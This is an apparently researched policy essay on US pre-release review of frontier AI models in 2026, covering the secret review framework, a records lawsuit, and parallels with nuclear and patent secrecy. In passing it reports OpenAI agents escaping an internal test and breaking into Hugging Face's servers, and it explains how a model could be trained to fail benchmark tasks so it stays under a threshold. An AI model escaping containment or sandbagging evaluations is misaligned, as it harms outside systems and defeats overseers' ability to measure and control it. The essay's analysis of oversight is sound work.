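OpenAI presents its cooperation with the government over GPT-5.6 as voluntary. The Center for American Progress thinks it was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government punish Anthropic.

Refusing would have been a serious risk for OpenAI. On 26 June, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks and had no return date. OpenAI could accept a delay of perhaps two weeks, or launch on schedule and risk a shutdown of unknown length after customers had started building on the model. It also had a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. OpenAI's executives would have recognized what was at risk even without a threat from officials.

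Cooperation also had advantages for OpenAI. If Altman was right, it was the quickest route to a general launch. It gave the company a chance to influence the rules, since it was working with the administration on what it called "a repeatable process for future model releases". The preview also let OpenAI check whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. At first, waiting was less of a competitive disadvantage than usual, because Fable 5, the main rival to GPT-5.6, did not return until 1 July.

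OpenAI seems to have offered the early previews freely, since they began before the action against Anthropic. The customer-by-customer limits look much more like the result of pressure, because OpenAI had not expected them, its safety policy did not require them, and it publicly complained about them while complying.

Roytburg and Nolan cite two critics who see a licensing system in the government's recent actions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the system a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. That description fits the Fable 5 directive better than the GPT-5.6 case, because officials publicly invoked no legal power to restrict GPT-5.6's release. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" regime without consistent rules, which is closer to what happened to OpenAI.

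Records of the June conversations would be the best evidence of whether officials pressured OpenAI to delay the release. If an official mentioned export controls or federal contracts while asking for a delay, the request was a threat, and that would be relevant to a court considering informal pressure. Evidence that another developer had declined a similar request without penalty would also help. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing the changes it made to GPT-5.6, which would show whether officials had found problems that the company would have wanted to fix anyway.

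## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing models

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary procedure for reviewing frontier models before release. They met the deadline with a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". These details are public only because a nonprofit sued for the text, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny. Almost everything else known about the contents comes from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to reporters anonymously.

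### The briefing of 4 August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On Monday 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but would not tell Axios when companies would start using it. White House staff presented the final version to a larger group the next day. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among the attendees. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) also lists Google. Fewer companies may have heard the details, since a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said that only a handful were in the briefing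 room when officials discussed the framework.

Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Even the companies they had consulted were essentially relying on memory, Axios reported. Companies that were not invited had not seen it. Some in the industry complained of getting little guidance, while others thought this was unavoidable for a framework that would change with the technology.

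Photographs of the framework were banned even though the White House treated it as unclassified, unlike the benchmark and the threshold for covered models. The official who announced the framework told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was unclassified but withheld at least until October, when the government claimed a national security exemption for it during the lawsuit.

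### What the framework reportedly contains

The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, according to several people who described the briefings to Axios. It apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One source said the government's message to developers was that they would know a frontier model when they were making one. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of such models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition, the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. It is unclear how these descriptions relate to the classified cyber threshold. Perhaps the general description tells a company when to contact the government, and testing against the threshold then determines whether the model is covered.

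A submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios' sources said that "employees" would have limited access during the 30-day review, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this restriction may be the framework's most burdensome term for developers, because AI companies use unreleased models for their own programming and research. Section 3 of the order does not address internal use, but the restriction would give the government some influence over it for models that developers chose to submit.

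Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release instead of early versions. Testing at that stage measures roughly what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems before launch. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, and no single office is in charge. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to begin the process or who in government would see their models.

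### Open-weight models and incident reports

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told companies on 4 August that they might add such models later, according to the Daily Signal.

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, defended the exemption in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He argued that the framework depends on cooperation and was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is surely right about the Chinese developers, who have little reason to show their models to American officials. But American companies also publish weights, and the exemption looks backwards for their models. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The exemption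 must also depend on the developer's stated plans, because every model's weights are private before release.

Experts disagree about who gains from the framework. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer closed models that the government had supposedly approved. Some were unsure whether they could submit a model at all.

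The framework also lacks a process for companies to publicly report harm that advanced models cause before their release. This gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Congress has passed no law on reporting such incidents, and Axios found that existing state laws did not cover this one. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The White House framework may still provide for confidential reports to officials, since Axios' sources said only that it lacks public ones.

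OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in on 26 August. The same day, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that sued for the framework, contrasted this openness with the government's silence in its *Complaint* (2026). It argued that outside evaluators cannot know whether the federal review tests for this kind of escape. But the public got a detailed account only because OpenAI chose to give one, and another developer could have chosen not to.

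### The case for secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document is still evolving, according to the Daily Signal. The second reason is weak because agencies routinely publish rules and amend them later, but the national security reason is stronger.

A developer that knows a threshold can aim just below it. Suppose the classified benchmark had 200 hacking tasks and a model became a covered frontier model by solving 120. A company could avoid designation by stopping improvements to its model's hacking at 118, or by training it to fail a few tasks, even though the model would be nearly as dangerous as one that qualified. President Biden's published threshold of 10^26 operations had the same weakness, because a developer could stop training just short of it. If the tasks became public, they could also end up in training data. A model might then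 score well because it had seen the answers, which would make its score a poor measure of its ability.

Test content could help attackers more directly, because a realistic hacking test has to include realistic flaws and ways to exploit them. A test that the NSA helps build may also draw on methods the agency wants to keep for itself. Even the list of trusted partners has some value to a criminal, because it identifies organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool that someone might steal.

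Companies also share more when competitors cannot read what they say. In a voluntary review, a developer that doubts the government will keep its information confidential can withhold its training methods or embarrassing test results, or decline to take part. The administration prefers to rely on voluntary cooperation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulation and called for deeper collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

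These are good reasons to protect the test, the threshold and whatever companies submit, but they are much less convincing for a seven-page description of the procedure. Nobody can game a deadline or a route of appeal the way a developer can game a score. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction, telling the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Some of the security requirements for storing a model could help a thief, but officials could redact those lines and publish the rest.

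### Planning, competition and favouritism

Companies complain that they cannot plan around unpublished rules. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under President George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box". The government can reply that the review is voluntary, that any developer may ask whether its model is covered, and that the companies most likely to be affected have seen the text. This is a fair answer to OpenAI, but it does not help a company that was not at the briefing, or a customer deciding whether to build a product on a model whose release might be delayed.

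Large developers have an advantage because they helped shape the framework and know what officials will look for. Smaller and open-source companies were generally not part of the discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). But the review mostly burdens the leading developers. Companies with less advanced systems will probably not be covered, Axios' sources said, and can launch without waiting for a review. For now, that may well be worth more to them than seeing the framework. If one of them caught up, however, it would face a procedure that its largest rivals had commented on in draft.

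Favouritism is hard to detect when nobody publishes the criteria. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has already played companies off against one another and retaliated against AI developers, and so has not earned blind trust. The open-weight exemption is an example of the difficulty. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the briefing. There are ordinary policy reasons for the exemption, and no evidence that Huang obtained it, but outsiders have no official explanation against which to check a suspicion of favouritism.

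Defenders of secrecy could point out that inspectors general, judges and congressional committees can examine confidential programmes without making them public, though this works only if they can see the documents.

### Congress without the text

On 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic U.S. senators sent nine questions to six senior officials, including Lutnick and Cairncross. The senators asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, which officials were responsible, how a company could appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked about changes that officials "formally or informally" tell a developer to make, particularly under threat of export controls, and how the government keeps records of them. OpenAI's unexplained "many changes" to GPT-5.6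 would be an example if officials had asked for them.

The senators accepted that officials might have had real security concerns in June, but worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the government suspended Fable 5, though share prices rise for many reasons. The Hugging Face break-in is a better example. The victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests.

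They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. About six weeks after that deadline, Conner wrote in the legal publication *Lawfare* that open questions still included which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Pressure also came from outside Congress. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but said it had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that members of Congress need the text because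 they are writing their own rules for frontier AI. California's legislators also lacked the text they needed at the end of their session, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

Congress can legislate without seeing a voluntary framework, and several members have drafted bills. It can also ask for a confidential briefing. But legislators who don't know how the existing review works may duplicate it or require a procedure that has already failed. Withholding the framework also hurts the administration, because it can't persuade others to copy its model for oversight without showing it to them.

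### The NSA's roles and the proposal for outside assessors

The NSA helps write the classified test, and the agency's director applies it. Senator Budd interpreted the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers. An error in the test could therefore go unnoticed. If the test overrated a model's hacking skills, for example, the developer would see only the result, and the agency that helped write the test would be defending it.

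Other agencies advise the director, but this is a limited check because they belong to the same administration. The agency's defenders can say that those agencies also help build the benchmark, and that few other institutions have the expertise.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a remedy that would keep the test classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department, and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the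 final decision.

NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for selecting trusted partners based on an organisation's function. A rural hospital or a water company could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask which criterion it had failed. The criteria would not reveal test content, so the main security argument against publication does not apply.

The proposal is modest and practical, and it accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, which matters when the whole review lasts at most 30 days. Its main weakness is that the research centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell,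 a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have also urged the administration to require independent testing.

### What freedom-of-information law requires

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to publish generally applicable rules and statements of general policy in the Federal Register. Agencies must also make available, without a request, their final opinions, other policy statements they have adopted, and staff manuals that affect the public. A person can request any other record. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond and must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of the record is exempt, the agency must release what it can reasonably separate from the rest. A requester who gets nothing can sue, and the agency must then justify its refusal.

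Congress wrote these rules partly to prevent "secret law", rules and interpretations that an agency applies but will not show to the people they affect. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to withhold advice they receive before a decision, but not documents that explain the final decision or state the policy they are following. Under the Act, an agency generally may not use a rule against someone if it failed to publish the rule as required, unless that person had actual notice of it. The companies at the August briefing arguably had notice, while those without an invitation did not.

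Whether the framework counts as secret law is debatable. It binds nobody, so the government can describe it as an offer to companies that wish to cooperate. But officials appear to be using it to help decide who gets early access to powerful models, which affects companies that never agreed to cooperate. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told the Daily Signal that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

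The Act covers the Executive Office of the President, but the Supreme Court has excluded the president's immediate staff and units that exist only to advise him. A request to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would therefore fail, although the order gives her a role in building the test. Protect Democracy instead sent its request to the national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Congress created both offices. The science office has its own freedom-of-information regulations, and the cyber office proposed some in March 2026. Both offices handled the request, so the dispute has so far been about the Act's exemptions.

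### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, filed requests on 7 August with those two offices, as well as with the Treasury and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It asked them to hurry because new models were passing through the review every few weeks. The cyber director's office replied that it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources. Commerce and the Treasury did not reply in time, and Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September.

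The science office soon released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, said it was withholding in full all 30 records it had found. Its list of those records, summarised by Bot Mutiny, is the most informative official document about the framework so far.

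| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a separate secrecy statute; internal and presidential communications | Whether someone with authority classified it, and when |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal and presidential communications, including legal advice | Whether any record explains the legal authority for the final framework |
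| 28 messages to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the same secrecy statute; confidential business information | Whether partners' names are really the developers' secrets |

The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. In August a White House official described the framework as unclassified, and staff had shown it to company employees. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified the text later, or only parts of it are classified. The executive order on classification permits officials to classify a document after someone requests it, but only under the direction of a senior official, and never to hide wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment. Judges usually defer to the government's view of the damage that disclosure might cause, so the exemption could still be the government's strongest argument,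 and the best ground for challenging it is the timing of the classification.

The other claims look weaker when applied to the framework itself. The secrecy statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and a procedure that officials wrote themselves does not obviously fit that description. The exemption for internal deliberations suits a draft much better than a final text, especially one that officials have presented to outside companies. A claim of presidential confidentiality can cover final documents, but it has limits. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington described the government's approach as governance by "secret law" and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed widely among agencies.

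Partners' names are easier to defend as business information. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and many companies keep such lists private, but Anthropic announced 11 of its Project Glasswing partners in April.

The draft order is the only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority. It dates from three days after Trump cancelled the first signing ceremony, and more than two months before officials finished the framework. Officials may not have written a later legal analysis, perhaps because they thought a voluntary programme did not need one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions when it reported the refusal on 6 November, and none had emerged by early December.

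### Signs of the review in practice

The 28 messages show more about how the review works than any official statement does. They identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day the White House's request to OpenAI became public, and the latest from 17 September, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. One is a letter from the Commerce Department, possibly Lutnick's letter of 26 June about Mythos 5. Officials were evidently clearing individual organisations before the framework existed and continued after it was complete.

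This supports Sam Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval and is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial in July that companies needed permission. It also partly fits OpenAI's milder description, since the developers seem to have submitted the names and waited for an answer.

Other companies have taken part in some form. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and a source told Axios that companies cooperate partly to stay in the government's "good graces". The messages, as described, do not include the number of organisations that officials rejected, which would show how much control officials have. If they approved every name, the review may have done little more than take up developers' time, but if they refused many, the government was choosing the first users of the most powerful models.

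## Nuclear information and secret patents

Executive Order 14409 leaves a developer legally free to publish what it knows about its own model, but Congress has removed that freedom in two older fields. The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone works it out, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies stop a patent applicant from disclosing an invention. Both laws apply even to people who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

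### Restricted Data

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any law required it. From February 1940 some of them, led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers that might help Germany build a bomb. Probably the most important of these papers reported that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a reactor's chain reaction can keep going. According to a history cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper on restricting dangerous AI, German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

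The wartime Manhattan Project treated all atomic-energy information as "born classified", according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Congress kept this approach in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and in the 1954 Act that replaced it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page gives the current definition, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

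The definition has no exception for a private person who works something out from library books. Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information is open until an official marks it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified his work, as Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?*.

Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States, or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure it or to benefit a foreign nation. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

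Information leaves the category only when officials remove it. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires them to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Energy Department now does this work. The Defense Department must agree to declassify data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the president settles disagreements. The two departments can also move such data into the ordinary system for defence secrets, and since 2013 they have been able to move weapon designs back. These provisions set no deadline for making anything public.

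### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly magazine with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. With the Energy Department's permission, he spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing staff, and he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works.

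On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that much of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day and on 26 March issued a preliminary injunction, a ban that lasts while a case continues (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979).

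Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts missing from public sources and could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a bomb. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

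Warren also had to explain why he was not following the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. He wrote that the history was years old and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference," he wrote, was that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear data. He added that he could have issued the ban without any statute, because publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. This claim is the weakest part of his opinion, because a danger that takes years to develop is hard to call immediate, and the government had argued that publication would make other countries more likely to get the bomb, or to get it sooner.

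Zhang and Henderson also criticise Warren's handling of the Act's requirement that the magazine have "reason to believe" the article would cause injury. They think he assumed this requirement was met once he had found the information dangerous.

The most important evidence was classified, so Warren held one hearing in public and another behind closed doors. Morland and the editors declined security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and saw the evidence but could not discuss it with them, so Morland could not help answer secret criticisms of his own article. Warren turned down a suggestion that he appoint independent experts, and nobody cross-examined the government's witnesses. The defence was fortunate that Ray Kidder, who had assessed hydrogen-bomb designs at a government laboratory, came forward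 to dispute the witnesses' claims.

The secret leaked anyway, partly because of the lawsuit. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which no reader of open sources could have known for certain. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed official report on bomb design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren ruled in June that officials had declassified the report by mistake and that their error had not made its contents public.

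Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent another senator a letter describing a design he had deduced from public sources without seeing Morland's. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, a university encyclopedia entry, recounts that the government gave up its case and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeal judges had dismissed the case on 1 October without deciding who was right, according to the entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979).

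The case therefore settled very little law. One trial judge had found, on a preliminary record, that the Act applied to a magazine and was not too vague to enforce. His opinion does not bind other courts, and no higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows Congress to make a private person's own ideas secret. The government delayed publication by about six months, but in doing so it publicly confirmed that Morland was right.

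### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to build it, so the application could be useful to an enemy. Congress allowed temporary secrecy orders on applications during both world wars. It made the power permanent in 1951, when a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and expose the inventions they covered.

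Patent Office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive technologies. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that the current list is classified. The 1971 version, which the government has since released, covered chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Staff send a matching application to the relevant defence agency. If the agency's head thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the Patent and Trademark Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

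A secrecy order keeps the patent from being granted and forbids the inventor, and anyone else who knows about the invention, to disclose it. The mildest type is meant to prevent unlawful exports and still allows the inventor to apply for patents in certain countries. A stricter type requires the application to be handled like other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An inventor who violates an order may lose the patent and the right to compensation, and faces a fine and up to two years in prison.

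Each order lasts a year, but an agency can renew it indefinitely by giving notice that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor may petition the USPTO to lift or loosen the order. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defence agency, so the inventor is usually appealing to whoever requested the order. If the petition is refused, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though Nestor points out that it is hard to rebut an unexplained objection. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order, and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure.

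The law also provides for compensation. Once the Patent Office has found an invention patentable, its owner can claim damages from the agency and sue if the agency refuses. Alternatively, the owner can wait for the patent and go straight to court. A 1980 congressional report, quoted by Nestor, called this right "more illusory than real". The owner has to prove what a product would have earned if it had gone on the market.

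The Patent Office's counts appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "John Doe" orders are those imposed on private inventors. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
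| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 figures come from weaker sources, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and a video on patents called *Your patent sucks*, but the totals fit the official count for 2024 exactly. Over the six years agencies imposed 776 orders and lifted 111, so the annual renewal does little to limit how long orders last. The Navy and the Air Force accounted for most of the jump in 2024, and none of those orders applied to a private inventor. Most orders cover inventions by government staff or contractors, who can expect some secrecy. Private inventors received about one in eight of the new orders in these years, though in 2018 they received 43 of 85, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

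One private case reached a court. The Damnjanovics applied in 2007 to patent a way of protecting military and civil aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had the application put under a secrecy order. After the order ended, they sued for compensation and argued that the ban on describing their invention to possible customers had violated the First Amendment. In 2015 a federal judge in Michigan declined to consider the free-speech claim because the order was no longer in force. Inventors can in theory sue while still under an order, but the government may then argue that the evidence is a state secret. The *Progressive* appeal and Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 also ended without a ruling after the government withdrew its restrictions.

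### What an executive order can copy

Both laws centre on a duty to keep one's own knowledge secret, enforced by the threat of prison. A president cannot impose that duty on AI developers by executive order. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would require a new statute, and they consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for one. Even with a statute, they expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. Compensation also depends on Congress, and Order 14409 offers developers none for a delay.

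Officials can keep their criteria secret without a statute authorizing it. The Patent Office's classified list resembles the classified threshold for covered frontier models, and outsiders are bad at guessing what either one covers. Nestor describes *Farag v. DTRA*, for example, in which an inventor thought his cheap method of enriching uranium was so dangerous that he asked for a secrecy order. The Defense and Energy departments refused, and he sued them without success.

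Britain's experience suggests that such criteria need not all be secret. In 2008 its patent office released its list of sensitive technologies with few deletions, while the American list of 2009 was released with everything below the broad headings blacked out. The two countries recognise some of each other's patent secrecy orders, so their lists probably overlap considerably. Defenders of secrecy reply that an adversary can combine harmless details into a revealing picture, but that justifies hiding some entries, hardly all of them. A list of topics is also safer to publish than a test-score cutoff, because an inventor cannot adjust a missile defence to fall just outside the list the way a developer could keep a model just under the cutoff.

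Informal requests have a long history too. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to print the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. The commission had a criminal statute behind its request, while the officials who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 did not cite one.

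| | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy orders | AI measures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | An order that creates no duty to take part; export law for the Fable 5 directive |
| Who decides | Energy Department, with the Defense Department on weapons | A defence agency, through the Patent Office | NSA director for designations; Commerce Secretary for the directive |
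| What is secret, and from whom | The information, from everyone without clearance | The invention, from everyone the inventor has no permit to tell | The test and threshold, from people without clearance; the review framework, from the public |
| Time limit | None | One year, renewable without limit | At most 30 days' access before partners; none in the directive |
| Route of appeal | A court hearing before any injunction | The agency, then the Commerce Secretary; courts for compensation | None in the order; very limited court review of the directive |
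| Effect on release | Bans disclosure | Bans disclosure and blocks the patent | No ban under the order; the directive closed Fable 5 for 18 days |

The entries on appeal are the most surprising. The government had to persuade a judge before it could stop a magazine from printing the design of a hydrogen bomb, but it only had to send a letter to take Fable 5 away from its customers.

The nuclear law may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that produces bomb instructions could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it combined them from public sources. They think a model with downloadable weights might be "born secret" if users could extract such information from it. A developer that keeps the weights private can filter the model's answers. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* reported that Anthropic has worked with the government's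 nuclear weapons agency on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear questions. No court has tested Zhang and Henderson's theory, and it would not help officials who worry about hacking, because Congress has created no equivalent of Restricted Data for software flaws.

The nuclear duty also begins earlier, as soon as the information exists, while the AI review begins when a developer chooses to request one. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, calls this gap an "undisclosed-models loophole" and cites reports that Anthropic had finished training a successor to Mythos in late June without facing export controls. It wants developers to disclose any system at or above the frontier, whatever its stage of development. Officials would then know about a model from its creation, which is also when the Atomic Energy Act gives them control of a bomb design, but disclosure would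 not by itself forbid the developer to talk about the model.

### When several people can make the same discovery

Secrecy can work even when rivals can make the same discovery, if they are slow or unlucky. The German measurement of graphite is the best example. Warren gave another from the late 1930s, when French physicists overlooked part of the idea of a chain reaction and nobody noticed for about a year. He argued that delay can be valuable in itself, and noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

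It is hard to say how much secrecy slowed the spread of the hydrogen bomb, because most countries lacked the factories and materials as well as the design. By 1979 determined amateurs could work out the design. Morland and Hansen each produced a version, and the ban on publishing Morland's did not stop Hansen.

Each additional rival shortens the likely life of a secret. Suppose each rival has a 10 per cent chance per year of making the discovery independently. The secret then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year if there is one rival, but only about 35 per cent (0.9^10) if there are ten. Over two years with ten rivals, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. AI developers' secrets probably last less time than this, because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and learn from each launch what is possible. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's exploit-writing score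 less than three months after Anthropic announced that model.

Unless it covered every leading developer, including those in China, secrecy about methods would therefore cause a delay of months in AI, compared with perhaps years in nuclear physics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this problem by proposing a treaty to restrict dangerous AI research. It cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents and acknowledges that officials would have to keep updating the list of forbidden subjects.

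Another weakness of the patent system is that its secrecy orders apply only to inventors who seek patents. In 1979 the director of the NSA, which had been criticized for secrecy orders on cryptography, said that if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". An AI developer does not need a patent to sell a model, and can protect its methods as trade secrets.

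The case for secrecy is stronger for a model's weights than for the ideas behind it. Someone who reads Morland's article still needs plutonium, a large industry and years of work to build a hydrogen bomb, while someone who steals the weights of Mythos 5 has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. The theft is harmful even if a rival has already built a similar model, because each additional copy is one more that somebody can misuse. Anthropic already keeps those weights secret for commercial reasons, without a government order.

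## Cryptography under voluntary review and export licences

Encryption software resembles an AI model more closely than a bomb design does. Ordinary businesses need it, private researchers invented some of its most important methods, and anyone with a copy can use it at once. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments, but it can keep the NSA from reading a foreign army's orders. From the late 1970s the US government tried to slow the spread of encryption with secrecy orders, voluntary review and export licences, but it gave up most of the effort in 2000.

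### The disputes of 1977 and 1978

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

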